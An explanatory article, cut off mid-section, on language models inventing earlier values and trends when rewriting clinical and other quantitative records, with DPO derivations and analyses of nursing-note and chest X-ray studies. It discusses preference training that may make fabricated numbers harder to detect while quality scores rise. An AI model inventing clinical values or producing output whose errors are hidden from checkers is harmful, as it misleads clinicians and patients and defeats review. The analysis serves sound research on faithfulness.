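# Invented numerical trajectories when language models restate quantitative records

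## How a model can get numbers wrong when it rewrites a record

People often use language models, which are programs that generate text, to rewrite documents. A model might turn a nurse's shorthand into a readable note, a company's annual report into a page of highlights, or a table of measurements into a paragraph. The original document is the record, and the rewritten version is a restatement if it should keep the record's facts. A model can get numbers wrong in a restatement, and a particularly awkward case is the invented numerical trajectory, in which the model describes how a quantity changed over time although the record contains no such history. Developers train most current models on judgements about which of two outputs is better, and it is unclear whether that training removes invented numbers or only makes them harder to notice.

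This example uses a constructed four-line hospital record. Furosemide is a drug that makes the kidneys pass more water, and creatinine is a blood marker of how well they work.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | Heart rate 88 beats/min, systolic blood pressure 112 mmHg |
| 09:30 | Creatinine 140 µmol/L, temperature 37.9 °C |
| 12:00 | Furosemide infusion reduced to 5 mg/h |
| 18:00 | Fluid since 08:00: 1,840 mL in, 1,190 mL out |

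A fluent restatement might read:

> At 08:00 the patient had a systolic blood pressure of 88 mmHg. By 09:30 the temperature had come down to 37.9 °C, and creatinine was 140 mmol/L. The furosemide infusion went from 10 mg/h to 5 mg/h at noon, and at 18:00 the fluid balance since the morning stood at +750 mL.

The paragraph reads smoothly but contains five errors. A clinician would probably question the creatinine figure, which is a thousand times too high, and perhaps the blood pressure, but the 10 mg/h looks ordinary.

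### The five parts of a numerical claim

Dividing a numerical claim into parts helps show what went wrong in each case. *CQE*, by Almasian, Kazakova and colleagues (2023), presents a program that extracts quantities from text and records each one's value, its unit, the thing it measures, and a marker of change that can be "up" or "down". Earlier work described in the paper also stores a time. Together these give five parts: the quantity measured, its value, its unit, the time and the direction of change. HL7's *Resource Observation*, the page on measurements in the FHIR standard for health-record data, similarly has separate fields for what someone measured, the result with its unit, and the time.

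| Error | Record | Restatement | Part that breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misattributed value | Heart rate 88 | Systolic pressure 88 | Quantity |
| Unit or scale error | 140 µmol/L | 140 mmol/L | Unit |
| Arithmetic error | 1,840 − 1,190 = 650 mL | +750 mL | Value |
| Unsupported trend | One reading, 37.9 °C | "had come down to 37.9 °C" | Direction |
| Invented earlier value | 5 mg/h from 12:00 | "from 10 mg/h" | Value, at a time for which the record has none |

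The invented earlier value differs from the other entries in the table because the sentence about the infusion makes two claims. The record supports the claim that the rate was reduced to 5 mg/h at noon, but nothing in it supports the claim that the rate was 10 mg/h before then. The unsupported temperature trend is similar because it also implies a higher earlier reading, though it doesn't give a number.

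A misattributed value can also be assigned to the wrong time, as when a summary gives last year's revenue as this year's, or to the wrong person. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024) calls such errors "context mismatch" and gives the example of 75 million in profit reported as 75 million in debt. Its other types are fabricated numbers, arithmetic errors and rounding errors. Work on charts uses similar categories. *VisText* (2023) separates captions that name the wrong category or period from those that give a wrong value or direction. It adds a type for captions that misdescribe the pace or steadiness of a trend, such as "steadily" for a series that fluctuates.

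Unit and scale errors vary in severity. In its catalogue of mistakes in reading documents, *ParseBench-2* (2026) lists a lost scale, where 412.5 million becomes 412500000 with no note of the change, separately from a wrong stated unit, such as "USD thousands" over figures in millions. A careful reader can recover from the lost scale, but the wrong label makes every figure wrong by a factor of a thousand while leaving the digits unchanged. People make similar errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorts published corrections into much the same categories, with separate ones for units, dates, and numbers that gain or lose a digit.

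### Supported is not the same as true

A claim is supported if the record states it or if correct arithmetic on the record's values yields it. This test compares the claim only with the record, so an unsupported claim can still be true and a supported one false. If the infusion did run at 10 mg/h before noon, the restatement is true but unsupported, because the 10 can't be derived from those four lines. If the nurse typed 1,190 mL for an output of 1,910 mL, a balance of +650 mL is supported but false, because the actual balance was −70 mL.

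Researchers usually call support by the source "faithfulness" and truth "factuality", though *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that usage varies. "Hallucination" covers failures of either. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a summary that calls water odorless is correct but unfaithful if the source passage contains the statement that water has a smell. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) calls such cases "factual hallucinations".

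Researchers disagree about whether unsupported additions matter. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, defend additions that improve a summary and agree with background knowledge. In their example, a model summarizing an article about a London mayoral election added the year 2016, which was correct but not in the article. That defense is reasonable for the year of an election, but not for an infusion rate, because general knowledge can't establish what one patient was receiving at eleven in the morning. A model that writes 10 mg/h without support in the record has guessed, even if the figure is right. The same reasoning applies to suspected mistakes in the record. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, argue that a program extracting facts from clinical notes should keep a patient's reported symptoms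 even where they conflict with medical knowledge. A restatement can flag a doubtful figure, but silently replacing it prevents the reader from checking it.

Many numbers that do not appear in the record are legitimate. A model may use the fluid line to write "+650 mL" (subtraction) or "about 1.8 litres in" (rounding). It may also convert the creatinine to the unit common in American hospitals and write "1.6 mg/dL", which requires a conversion factor from outside the record but no new fact about the patient. Cao and colleagues checked numbers that they could not find in the source reports and found that, for one model, most came from operations like these. A wrong number can also appear in the record, as the 88 in the faulty restatement does. Algorithms that match each number to its source therefore need to do more than search for the digits.

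### Why "reduced to" leaves a gap

Notes and commentaries often contain phrases such as "weaned to 50%", where "weaned" means that staff lowered a form of support step by step. The phrase describes a fall but gives only the final value, and a model rewriting the record can invent the starting value. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls these invented numbers "false baseline values". For example, a model might rewrite a ventilator's recorded oxygen setting of 50% as a reduction from 60% to 50%.

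According to PreMOn's *Change_position_on_a_scale*, an entry from the FrameNet database of word meanings, words for movement along a scale involve a starting value, a final value, a direction and a difference. VerbNet's *caused_calibratable_cos-45.6.2*, a dictionary entry for "cut", "raise" and "reduce", treats the start, the end and the amount of change as parts of the event that a sentence may leave out. In its example, which includes all three, lawmakers cut a budget by 10%, from 1.46 to 1.3 million dollars.

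Any two of the starting value, the change and the final value determine the third, at least roughly. If a record reads "reduced by half to 5 mg/h", it supports adding "from 10 mg/h". One of PreMOn's examples is "Accidents increased 20% to 345", and if the 20% is rounded, the earlier count must have been 287 or 288. "Reduced to 5 mg/h" gives only the final rate, so any starting rate above 5 mg/h fits equally well.

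The wording does establish that a higher rate existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes how expressions can take information for granted, as when "China has stopped stockpiling metals" conveys that China used to stockpile them. *Preconditions and Projection* (Roberts and Simons, 2023) discusses how change-of-state words in general imply a prior state. The wording therefore supports the restatement "came down from a higher rate to 5 mg/h", though it is clumsy, but does not support replacing "a higher rate" with a number.

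The common English pattern for reporting change, "from X to Y", has a place for an earlier number even when the record doesn't give one. A database can mark a number as missing, and the HL7 standard has a field for the reason a result is absent. Ordinary prose has no customary way to leave a blank, so a careful writer drops the "from" phrase or adds that the earlier number is not in the record. Either choice takes numerical restraint, the tendency not to state a number when the record supplies none. Genres also have places where numbers usually appear. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that when models rewrote patients' own accounts in a clinical style, they added ages, vital signs and laboratory values that the patients had not given.

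### From next tokens to preferences

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a few digits) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, including the record and the part of the restatement already written. The software picks one, usually a probable one, appends it and runs the model again. Suppose the record gives no earlier rate for a furosemide infusion, but the output so far is "The furosemide infusion went from". Almost every natural continuation is a number, so a typical dose such as 10 becomes a likely pick. In a sense the mistake was already made at "from", because that word calls for an earlier rate.

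Initial training on large text collections adjusts the model to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with examples of the task, such as rough notes paired with good rewrites, so the model learns to imitate the rewrites. Maynez and colleagues point out that this objective does not necessarily reward faithfulness. The reference summaries in their data often contained true facts that were not in the articles, because the journalists who wrote the summaries drew on other knowledge. A model that imitates such examples learns to add facts as well as to summarize.

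Preference training instead uses preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same input, with one marked preferred and the other rejected by a person or another model. The older method first trains a separate reward model to predict these choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs with high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens this to supervised learning.

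The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons. It assumes that each output has a hidden reward and that the chance of someone preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues then express the reward through the language model itself, by how much more probable training has made the output than it was at the start. A term that depends only on the input drops out of the difference. The result is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible:

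$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the input, here the record with the instruction to rewrite it.
- $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one ("w" for win, "l" for lose).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
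- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole output $y$, which is the product of its token probabilities; $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts.
- $s(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities: positive if training has made the output more probable, negative if less.
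- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the loss holds the model near the reference.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

In one example pair, the input contains the line "Furosemide infusion reduced to 5 mg/h", the preferred output is "The infusion came down to 5 mg/h", and the rejected output is "The infusion came down from 10 to 5 mg/h". The reference model gives these outputs probabilities of 0.010 and 0.020, so the invented version is twice as likely. At the start of training, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms equal 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

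Some training on this pair has made the model somewhat more restrained with numbers. The probability of the preferred output has doubled to 0.020 (ratio 2, logarithm 0.693), and that of the rejected output has fallen to a quarter of its earlier value, 0.005 (ratio 0.25, logarithm −1.386). With β at 0.1, the value Fan and colleagues used, the number inside σ is 0.1 × (0.693 + 1.386) = 0.208. Then σ(0.208) is 0.552 and the loss is 0.595.

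The loss has no term that compares an output with the record, and the label doesn't include the reviewer's reason. If a reviewer prefers the version with "from 10" because it sounds more complete, the same formula raises the probability of the invented figure. If both outputs contain "from 10" and differ only in layout, the increase and decrease in the probability of those words roughly cancel, and the model learns the preferred layout.

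The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If they had fallen to 0.005 and 0.00125, both outputs would have become less likely, but the loss would still be 0.595. The lost probability has to go to other outputs, which may include "from 8 to 5 mg/h".

### What "hiding" could mean

The suspicion that preference training hides numerical errors could mean three things. One is that reviewers or automatic metrics score the trained model higher because its notes are tidier and more complete, while the number of invented values per note hardly changes. Training on preference pairs that differ only in layout would produce this result. Detecting it requires a separate count of unsupported numbers, before and after training, on the same records.

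Errors may also shift to wording that is harder to check. For example, in 100 restatements, invented earlier values might fall from 20 to 5 after training while unsupported phrases such as "continued to improve" rise from 10 to 25. The total would still be 30, but a check that looks only at digits would show a drop from 20 to 5. Zahraei and colleagues report a broadly similar shift for non-numerical claims, with departures from the source becoming less visible after DPO. A fair count of numerical errors has to include unsupported trends stated without values.

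The remaining possibility is that the text could contain as many errors as before training, or somewhat fewer, and still mislead more people because it is more convincing. Numbers already lend false claims some credibility, which *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) calls a "mirage of veracity". Presupposition may add to this effect, since people tend to adjust their beliefs to fit what a sentence takes for granted, and "had come down to 37.9 °C" implies an earlier, higher reading. Counting errors in the text cannot test this possibility. Testing it requires an experiment in which people read restatements from before and after training, with the record at hand, and the experimenters note which wrong numbers they catch.

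## Intensive care notes: invented earlier values after preference training

The clearest published example of invented earlier values comes from intensive care nursing notes. Fan and colleagues used DPO to train a small language model to rewrite these notes in a professional style. Clinicians rated the rewritten notes more accurate after training. Yet in the one example the team printed in full, the trained model's version includes three earlier ventilator settings that are not in the original note, while the version from the same model before training includes none.

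The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymized intensive care records from a Boston hospital, covering 2001 to 2012. Fan and colleagues selected nursing notes about patients with heart failure and removed duplicates and notes of fewer than 50 words, which left 8,838. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, an open model from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters, because a hospital can run it on its own server without sending patient data elsewhere. Their prompt asked for a "clear, professional format", with full words in place of non-medical abbreviations, a proper structure and no loss of clinical accuracy. It included no instruction about values missing from a note. They trained the model in a single pass over 21,210 preference pairs, which took an hour or two on one graphics processor.

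### Higher scores

Two automatic scores rose clearly. BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text, rose from 0.173 to 0.318, and BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare meaning, rose from 0.828 to 0.891. Neither score measures whether the numbers match the original note. The references were rewrites by a GPT model, and the preferred texts in training were rewrites of the same kind, so a model that had only learned GPT's phrasing would also score higher. ROUGE-1, which measures how many of the reference's single words reappear, rose only from 0.735 to 0.762. Much of the BLEU gain therefore probably reflects closer phrasing rather than recovered content.

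It is also unclear whether these scores come from notes the model had not seen. The team built its pairs from 7,070 of the 8,838 notes (80%), which suggests it held back the rest for testing, but it reports the averages as "over all notes".

Clinical experts also reviewed 100 notes from each group and scored them from 0 to 100.

| | Mistral before DPO | Mistral after DPO | GPT rewrites | Notes written by clinicians |
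|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2 | 79.6 | 94.1 | 98.0 |
| Completeness | 62.8 | 77.3 | 92.7 | 97.5 |
| Logical consistency | 67.4 | 81.5 | 95.3 | 98.3 |
| Readability | 76.1 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
| Structural clarity | 83.7 | 89.7 | 95.9 | 98.5 |

The gain of 14.4 points in accuracy is large and statistically significant. However, Fan and colleagues do not report how many experts took part, how closely they agreed, or how much a false number lowers the score. A rewrite might gain several points for including a glucose value that the earlier version left out, and lose few or none for stating an oxygen setting that nobody recorded.

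### One ventilator note, value by value

In the printed example, staff were gradually reducing a patient's ventilator support. Inspiratory pressure is the pressure with which the machine pushes air in. PEEP, or positive end-expiratory pressure, is the lower pressure it maintains in the lungs between breaths. FiO2 is the share of oxygen in the gas, and the I:E ratio compares time spent breathing in with time spent breathing out.

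| Quantity | Original note | Mistral before DPO | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspiratory pressure | Decreased to 22 | Weaned to 7.5 mmHg | From 12 to 7.5 |
| PEEP | Weaned to 7.5 | Missing | Missing |
| FiO2 | Weaned to 50% | Weaned to 50% | From 60% to 50% |
| I:E ratio | 1:1.5 | 1:1.5 | From 1:2 to 1:1.5 |
| Inspiratory time | 1.7 s | 1.7 s | 1.7 s |
| Tidal volume (air per breath) | 510–550 mL | 510–550 mL | 510–550 mL |
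| Inspiratory flow rate | Not recorded | Decreased to 22 L/min | Missing |

Every number in the pre-DPO version also appears in the original, but two are mislabelled. The 7.5 is the PEEP value, and the 22 is a pressure, not a flow rate. The model also added the units mmHg and L/min. Clinicians normally give ventilator pressures in centimetres of water.

After DPO, the added units and the flow rate are gone, but the 7.5 is still attached to the wrong pressure and the true inspiratory pressure of 22 is missing. A nurse relying on this version would think the machine was applying about a third of its actual pressure.

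The three earlier values differ in how well they fit the original. The 60% could be true, since the oxygen setting must have been higher before the staff weaned it to 50%. The 12 contradicts the original, because a pressure that decreased to 22 must have started above 22. A fall from 12 to 7.5 would be ordinary for PEEP, so the model may have produced a plausible history for PEEP and attached it to the other pressure. For the I:E ratio, the original contains only the current value and no sign that anyone changed it, so the model invented the change as well as the starting point. A move from 1:2 to 1:1.5 isn't even a reduction in support, since the machine would spend a larger share of each breath pushing air in.

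Both versions correctly report the same four of the six settings in the original. For this note, DPO removed two invented units and a false flow rate but added three invented earlier values.

The text the model saw probably did not contain the earlier settings. The printed original is in full sentences with the abbreviations spelled out, which is unusual for a bedside note, so the model may have been given a raw shorthand version that included them. But the GPT rewrite of the same note has none of them. Like the printed original, it gives PEEP "weaned to 7.5", FiO2 "to 50%" and an inspiratory pressure that "decreased to 22".

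Fan and colleagues print scores beside each version of the note, and the rewrite with three invented values has 79.6 for accuracy. All five scores beside each of the three rewrites match that group's average over 100 notes to the decimal, so they are not ratings of this note and don't show that clinicians approved of the rewrite. The original has 60.0 for accuracy, lower than all the rewrites. Fan and colleagues define accuracy as the preservation of factual clinical details, so the original should get full marks when compared with itself. The 60.0 must reflect something else, perhaps how professional the note looks.

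### A claimed reduction without a count

Fan and colleagues describe invented earlier values as a fault of the model before DPO. Their list of typical errors includes a note, row 700 in their data, in which that model wrote "FiO2 weaned from 60% to 50%" where the reference had only 50%. They state that DPO "reduced the frequency of such inconsistencies" and, in the list's heading, that it mitigated all the listed errors. In their comment on row 700, however, they write that the DPO-trained model "partially retained an incorrect baseline". It isn't clear what partially retaining a number would mean.

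The team gives no frequencies for invented values before or after training. They may well have become less common, since one note can't show what a model does across thousands, and sampling can change a model's output between runs. But the only pair of outputs that a reader can compare is evidence against a reduction, although the team chose it to illustrate progress and describes the trained model's notes there as "substantially more accurate". The printed example has no row number. If it is row 700, the two accounts contradict each other about which model invented the 60%. If it is a different note, both models produced the same false fall from 60% to 50%.

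Counting the invented earlier values would not be hard. For each note, a program could find every phrase of the form "from X to Y" in the two models' rewrites, and a person could check whether X appears in the original or can be calculated from it. Fan and colleagues name a public repository for the structured notes and the experiment's outputs, so others could do this without retraining a model.

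### When a preference pair bears on invented numbers

Whether DPO can reduce invented earlier values depends on what the preference pairs contain. Fan and colleagues had three texts for each of 7,070 notes: the original, a rewrite by Mistral before training, and a rewrite by GPT. They ranked the GPT rewrite highest and the original lowest. Three pairings per note would give exactly the 21,210 pairs, so they probably used all three, although they do not say so.

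The original is a strange choice for the bottom rank in a task that requires faithfulness. Its style may be poor, but it can't misstate its own numbers, so a pair that rejects it can't penalize an invented value. Suppose the original contains "FiO2 weaned to 50%", GPT keeps this wording, and Mistral adds "from 60%". A pair that prefers Mistral's version to the original then favors the text with the invented value.

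| Preferred text | Rejected text | Effect on the probability of "from 60%" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT: "to 50%" | Original: "to 50%" | No direct effect |
| GPT: "to 50%" | Mistral: "from 60% to 50%" | Lowers it |
| Mistral: "from 60% to 50%" | Original: "to 50%" | Raises it |

The Mistral rewrite is the rejected text in one pair and the preferred text in another. DPO weights all pairs equally at the start of training, so these two effects cancel exactly, leaving only the preference for the GPT text over the original. Those two texts agree about the oxygen setting. The pairs' weights become unequal during training, so the cancellation won't stay exact, but nothing in the design favours the faithful version.

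If Mistral invents nothing when it rewrites a note, none of that note's pairs involves earlier values. For example, the original ventilator note, the Mistral rewrite and the GPT rewrite all lack earlier settings. If the team trained on this note, its pairs could have affected labels and units, but they contained no example of an invented earlier value.

An experiment on a simpler feature shows how much this matters. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) counted the bold section headings in answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small model. It averaged 5.9 per answer. They then trained it with DPO on pairs of texts in which they controlled the number of headings. When both texts had three headings, the trained model still averaged about the same number, 6.1. When the preferred text had three and the rejected text had two, it averaged 81.1 and turned nearly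 every word into a heading. When the preference was reversed, it averaged 1.1.

Preference training leaves a habit alone when the paired texts match on it, but a small, consistent difference between them can push the habit far past anything in the training texts. This may explain the invented ventilator settings. In another of Fan and colleagues' examples, Mistral wrote only that glucose was "elevated" where the GPT rewrite had 307 mg/dL and an insulin dose. Training on many such pairs could make a model more specific in general, including about values that nobody recorded. The pairs that prefer Mistral over the original would have the opposite effect, because the preferred text is the vaguer one. Geng and colleagues studied headings, not numbers, so this explanation remains a guess.

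Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where DPO would end if training continued until the loss could fall no further:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ is how often the output $y$ occurs among the preferred texts for input $x$, and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ how often it occurs among the rejected ones.
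- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ mean the same as in the DPO loss.
- $\propto$ means that the results still need scaling so that all probabilities add up to 1.

The derivation treats the preferred and rejected texts as independent draws. If an output is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and training should not change how common that output is.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of the choice of pairings. For 100 notes, 20 of Mistral's rewrites contain an invented earlier value, compared with either two or none of GPT's rewrites and none of the originals. To simplify the calculation, outputs differ only in whether they contain such a value, and β is 0.1, so the exponent is 10.

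| Pairings used | GPT rewrites with an invented value | Preferred texts with one | Rejected texts with one | Share of outputs with one after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 in 100 | 24 of 300 | 20 of 300 | About 64% |
| All three | None | 20 of 300 | 20 of 300 | 20%, as before |
| Only those that prefer GPT | 2 in 100 | 4 of 200 | 20 of 200 | Almost none |

In the top row, each of the two faulty GPT rewrites is the preferred text in two pairs, which adds 4 to the 20 from Mistral. The ratio of 24 to 20 is 1.2, and raising it to the tenth power gives about 6.2. Real training would produce much smaller shifts, because a single pass with small steps stops far short of the limit and real texts differ in many other ways. The direction of the shift is more reliable than its size. Pairs in which a machine's rewrite is preferred to the record cancel the pressure against invention,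 and a few errors in the best-ranked texts are then enough to make training favour invention.

Those other differences can also interfere with training. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that when two texts differ in many irrelevant respects, it is harder for a model to learn the reason for the preference. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to make small corrections to answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used the corrected answers as the preferred texts. Training on these pairs gave better results on general benchmarks than training on three other sets, including one in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch. Fan and colleagues' pairs of GPT and Mistral rewrites resemble the from-scratch set. A pair made by small corrections would contain the same rewrite with and without "from 60%".

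Another remedy keeps the pairs but changes which sentences are used in training. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ignores false sentences in the preferred text and true sentences in the rejected one. In tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 68.4% with ordinary DPO and to 77.5% with this method. In the nursing notes, it would keep training from rewarding an invented "from 60%" when the Mistral rewrite is the preferred text. It would help less with a sentence like the one in the ventilator rewrite, which contains three invented earlier values alongside the correct FiO2 and I:E ratio. Separating those requires weighting individual tokens, which researchers have tried on chest X-ray reports.

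Developers can also choose rejected texts for their errors. *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* describes a system whose developers had a model write ultrasound reports from short spoken cues, then used a second program to score each report for accuracy and completeness. Only low-scoring reports became rejected texts, and the true report was the preferred text. The developers targeted errors such as attaching a size of 8.6 × 4.6 to the gallstones when it belonged to the gallbladder, which is the same kind of mistake as reporting a PEEP of 7.5 under the name of another pressure. Fan and colleagues instead ranked texts by their source, regardless of whether a particular rewrite contained an error.

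### Who checked the preferred texts

Pan and colleagues also found that higher-quality preferred texts consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected texts made little difference. This suggests that the results for the nursing notes depend mainly on the quality of the GPT rewrites, which Fan and colleagues describe inconsistently. In their methods, they call the rewrites "GPT-generated texts with expert verification" and treat them as the gold standard. In their limitations, they write that they generated the preference pairs "without human expert validation".

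Perhaps experts checked the GPT texts but not the ranking of each pair. That would reconcile the statements, but it would not show how thorough the check was. The team says elsewhere that it could obtain only 100 handwritten reference notes because it had so little access to clinical staff. Comparing 7,070 rewrites with their originals line by line would have taken those staff far more time.

Expert review can also introduce unsupported details, because a clinician who corrects a note may know things about the patient that the record lacks. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 clinical notes that clinicians had edited after a commercial system drafted them from recorded visits. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the system's input does not support.

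To test the effect of training on such edits, they used MIMIC-III discharge summaries. GPT-5.5 simulated the edits, drawing on summaries written by clinicians. They trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, not on preference pairs. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the overlap of medical terms with the clinicians' summaries rose from 0.253 to 0.380, but factual accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores for the other two models, from the Gemma and Llama families, moved in the same directions. Nurse practitioners compared summaries from before and after training for ten patients, and found the earlier version better supported in eight cases. Removing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented the loss of accuracy and kept much of the gain in overlap.

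This resembles one form of hiding, in which quality scores rise while unsupported content persists or grows. It also shows that a closer match with reference texts proves little, and BLEU and BERTScore in the nursing experiment measure that kind of match. But Jeong and colleagues did not count numbers separately, and imitation training has no rejected texts that could train the model away from an error.

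Gu and colleagues found a related effect with DPO itself. In one variant, the model had a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not the rejected ones. Although the preferred answers should have been better, training on these pairs lowered the share of correct sentences to 39.4%, about ten points below the untrained model. The trained model stated many more correct facts than before, but also nearly three times as many false ones. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused this.

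Something similar could have happened with the longer nursing notes. Fan and colleagues limited each prompt to 512 tokens, including the instructions, and do not explain what happened to notes that didn't fit. If the software cut them short while the GPT rewrites covered the full notes, the preferred text would contain values missing from the model's input, and training would make the model more likely to state them anyway.

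### Later tests on the same hospital's notes

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the nursing experiment. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) is the nearest later comparison. The researchers had three small models, including a later version of Mistral-7B, rephrase 4.6 million notes from MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV, without training the models further. For 25 of the notes, they used Google's Gemini 2.5 models to split each rewrite into single claims and check every claim against the original. The original supported 97% of the claims by Mistral and 90% of those by Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral's rewrites averaged about 105 claims, so roughly three claims per note were unsupported.

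The errors they list include numbers under the wrong label, as in the ventilator note. One rewrite gave a patient's blood pressure reading of 142 as the number of breaths per minute. Another gave the blood pressure as 18/97, where 18 was the breathing rate. In a third case, the database's privacy filter had masked the number of alcoholic drinks per day, and the model filled the visible gap with a likely figure, "approximately 1–2". This is a failure of numerical restraint, although it doesn't involve a change over time.

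The list includes no invented earlier value, but it is a set of examples, not a count. The 25 notes were discharge summaries and radiology reports. Models may make the error more often with nursing notes, because these regularly contain phrases such as "weaned to". Liu and colleagues also tested rewriting only without DPO, so their results can't show what preference training would change. No published test seems to cover the strongest models of 2026 on nursing notes. Jeong and colleagues used GPT-5.5, but only to simulate and sort the edits.

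## Chest X-ray reports: comparisons with a scan the model never saw

The ventilator study provides little evidence about preference training aimed at invented history, because its pairs rarely isolated that error. Research on chest X-rays addresses the problem more directly. A model given a single X-ray often writes "unchanged" or "interval increase" (an increase since the previous examination) in its report, although it has no earlier image to compare. One team built nearly 20,000 preference pairs to train models to stop making these comparisons.

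Chest X-ray reporting is strictly a form of image description, and the invented trajectories usually have a direction but no values. It is useful here because the error is easier to isolate than in a nursing note, where a reader has to work out whether the text supports an earlier value. A single X-ray can't show whether a patch on the lung grew since last week, so a claim that it did is unsupported unless accompanying text supplies the history.

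### Training reports that contain more than the image

Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) described the cause early on in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*. Radiologists usually write a follow-up report with the earlier scans at hand, but developers pair that report with the new image alone and train a model to reproduce the text. The model can learn from the image what fluid around a lung looks like, but not whether there is more of it than before. It still does well in training by writing "unchanged" about as often as radiologists do, so it learns to use the word without the evidence they had for it.

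Ramesh and colleagues searched MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and their reports, for 18 keywords that can refer to an earlier examination. They found at least one in 173,822 reports, or 76.3%. The true share of reports with comparisons is probably somewhat lower, because "change" also appears in phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine", which describe a current condition.

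The researchers tried to prevent these comparisons by editing the training text. They trained a small language model to mark each word of a report as one to keep or remove, and ran it over the whole collection. This reduced the number of keywords in the training text by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. They then retrained a system that assembles reports from existing sentences, and its output came slightly closer to reference reports from which medical annotators had removed the comparisons.

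Deletion also left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours," where "unchanged" had been the only information given. A faithful edit would need to say what the contours look like, which the original sentence doesn't.

### Preference pairs that differ in the comparisons

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, tried to correct the model after its original training, which they left unchanged. The model joined an image encoder to Llama2-Chat-7b, an open language model from 2023, and was trained on MIMIC-CXR to write reports. To build the preference pairs, they had GPT-4 label every line of 20,000 reports containing the letters "compar".

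| GPT-4's label | Original line | Line in the edited report |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | "Heart is enlarged" | Unchanged |
| Partly a comparison | "Consolidation has worsened" | "Consolidation is present" |
| Nothing but a comparison | "Cardiac size is unchanged" | Deleted |

Each pair had the edited report as the preferred text and the original as the rejected one. The team discarded malformed GPT-4 responses and reports that were empty after editing, leaving 19,806 pairs.

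The rejected comparisons were often true, since the radiologist had seen the earlier scan. Training makes the model less likely to write them because its input does not include that scan. In the nursing pairs, by contrast, the rejected original was the record itself. The X-ray pairs are also much closer to minimal corrections, because the two texts share every line GPT-4 did not change.

Those shared lines can still affect training. The standard DPO loss compares whole outputs, so Banerjee and colleagues tried a version that gives less weight to them. It replaces the score $s(y)$ in the DPO loss with a weighted sum:

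$$s_\gamma(y)=\sum_{i} w_i\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})}$$

- $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the report, and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it.
- $x$ is now the image and any accompanying text.
- $w_i$ is 1 for tokens in lines that GPT-4 rewrote or deleted, including the rewritten versions, and $\gamma$ for all other tokens.
- $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. At 1 the formula gives standard DPO, and at 0 training ignores the shared lines.

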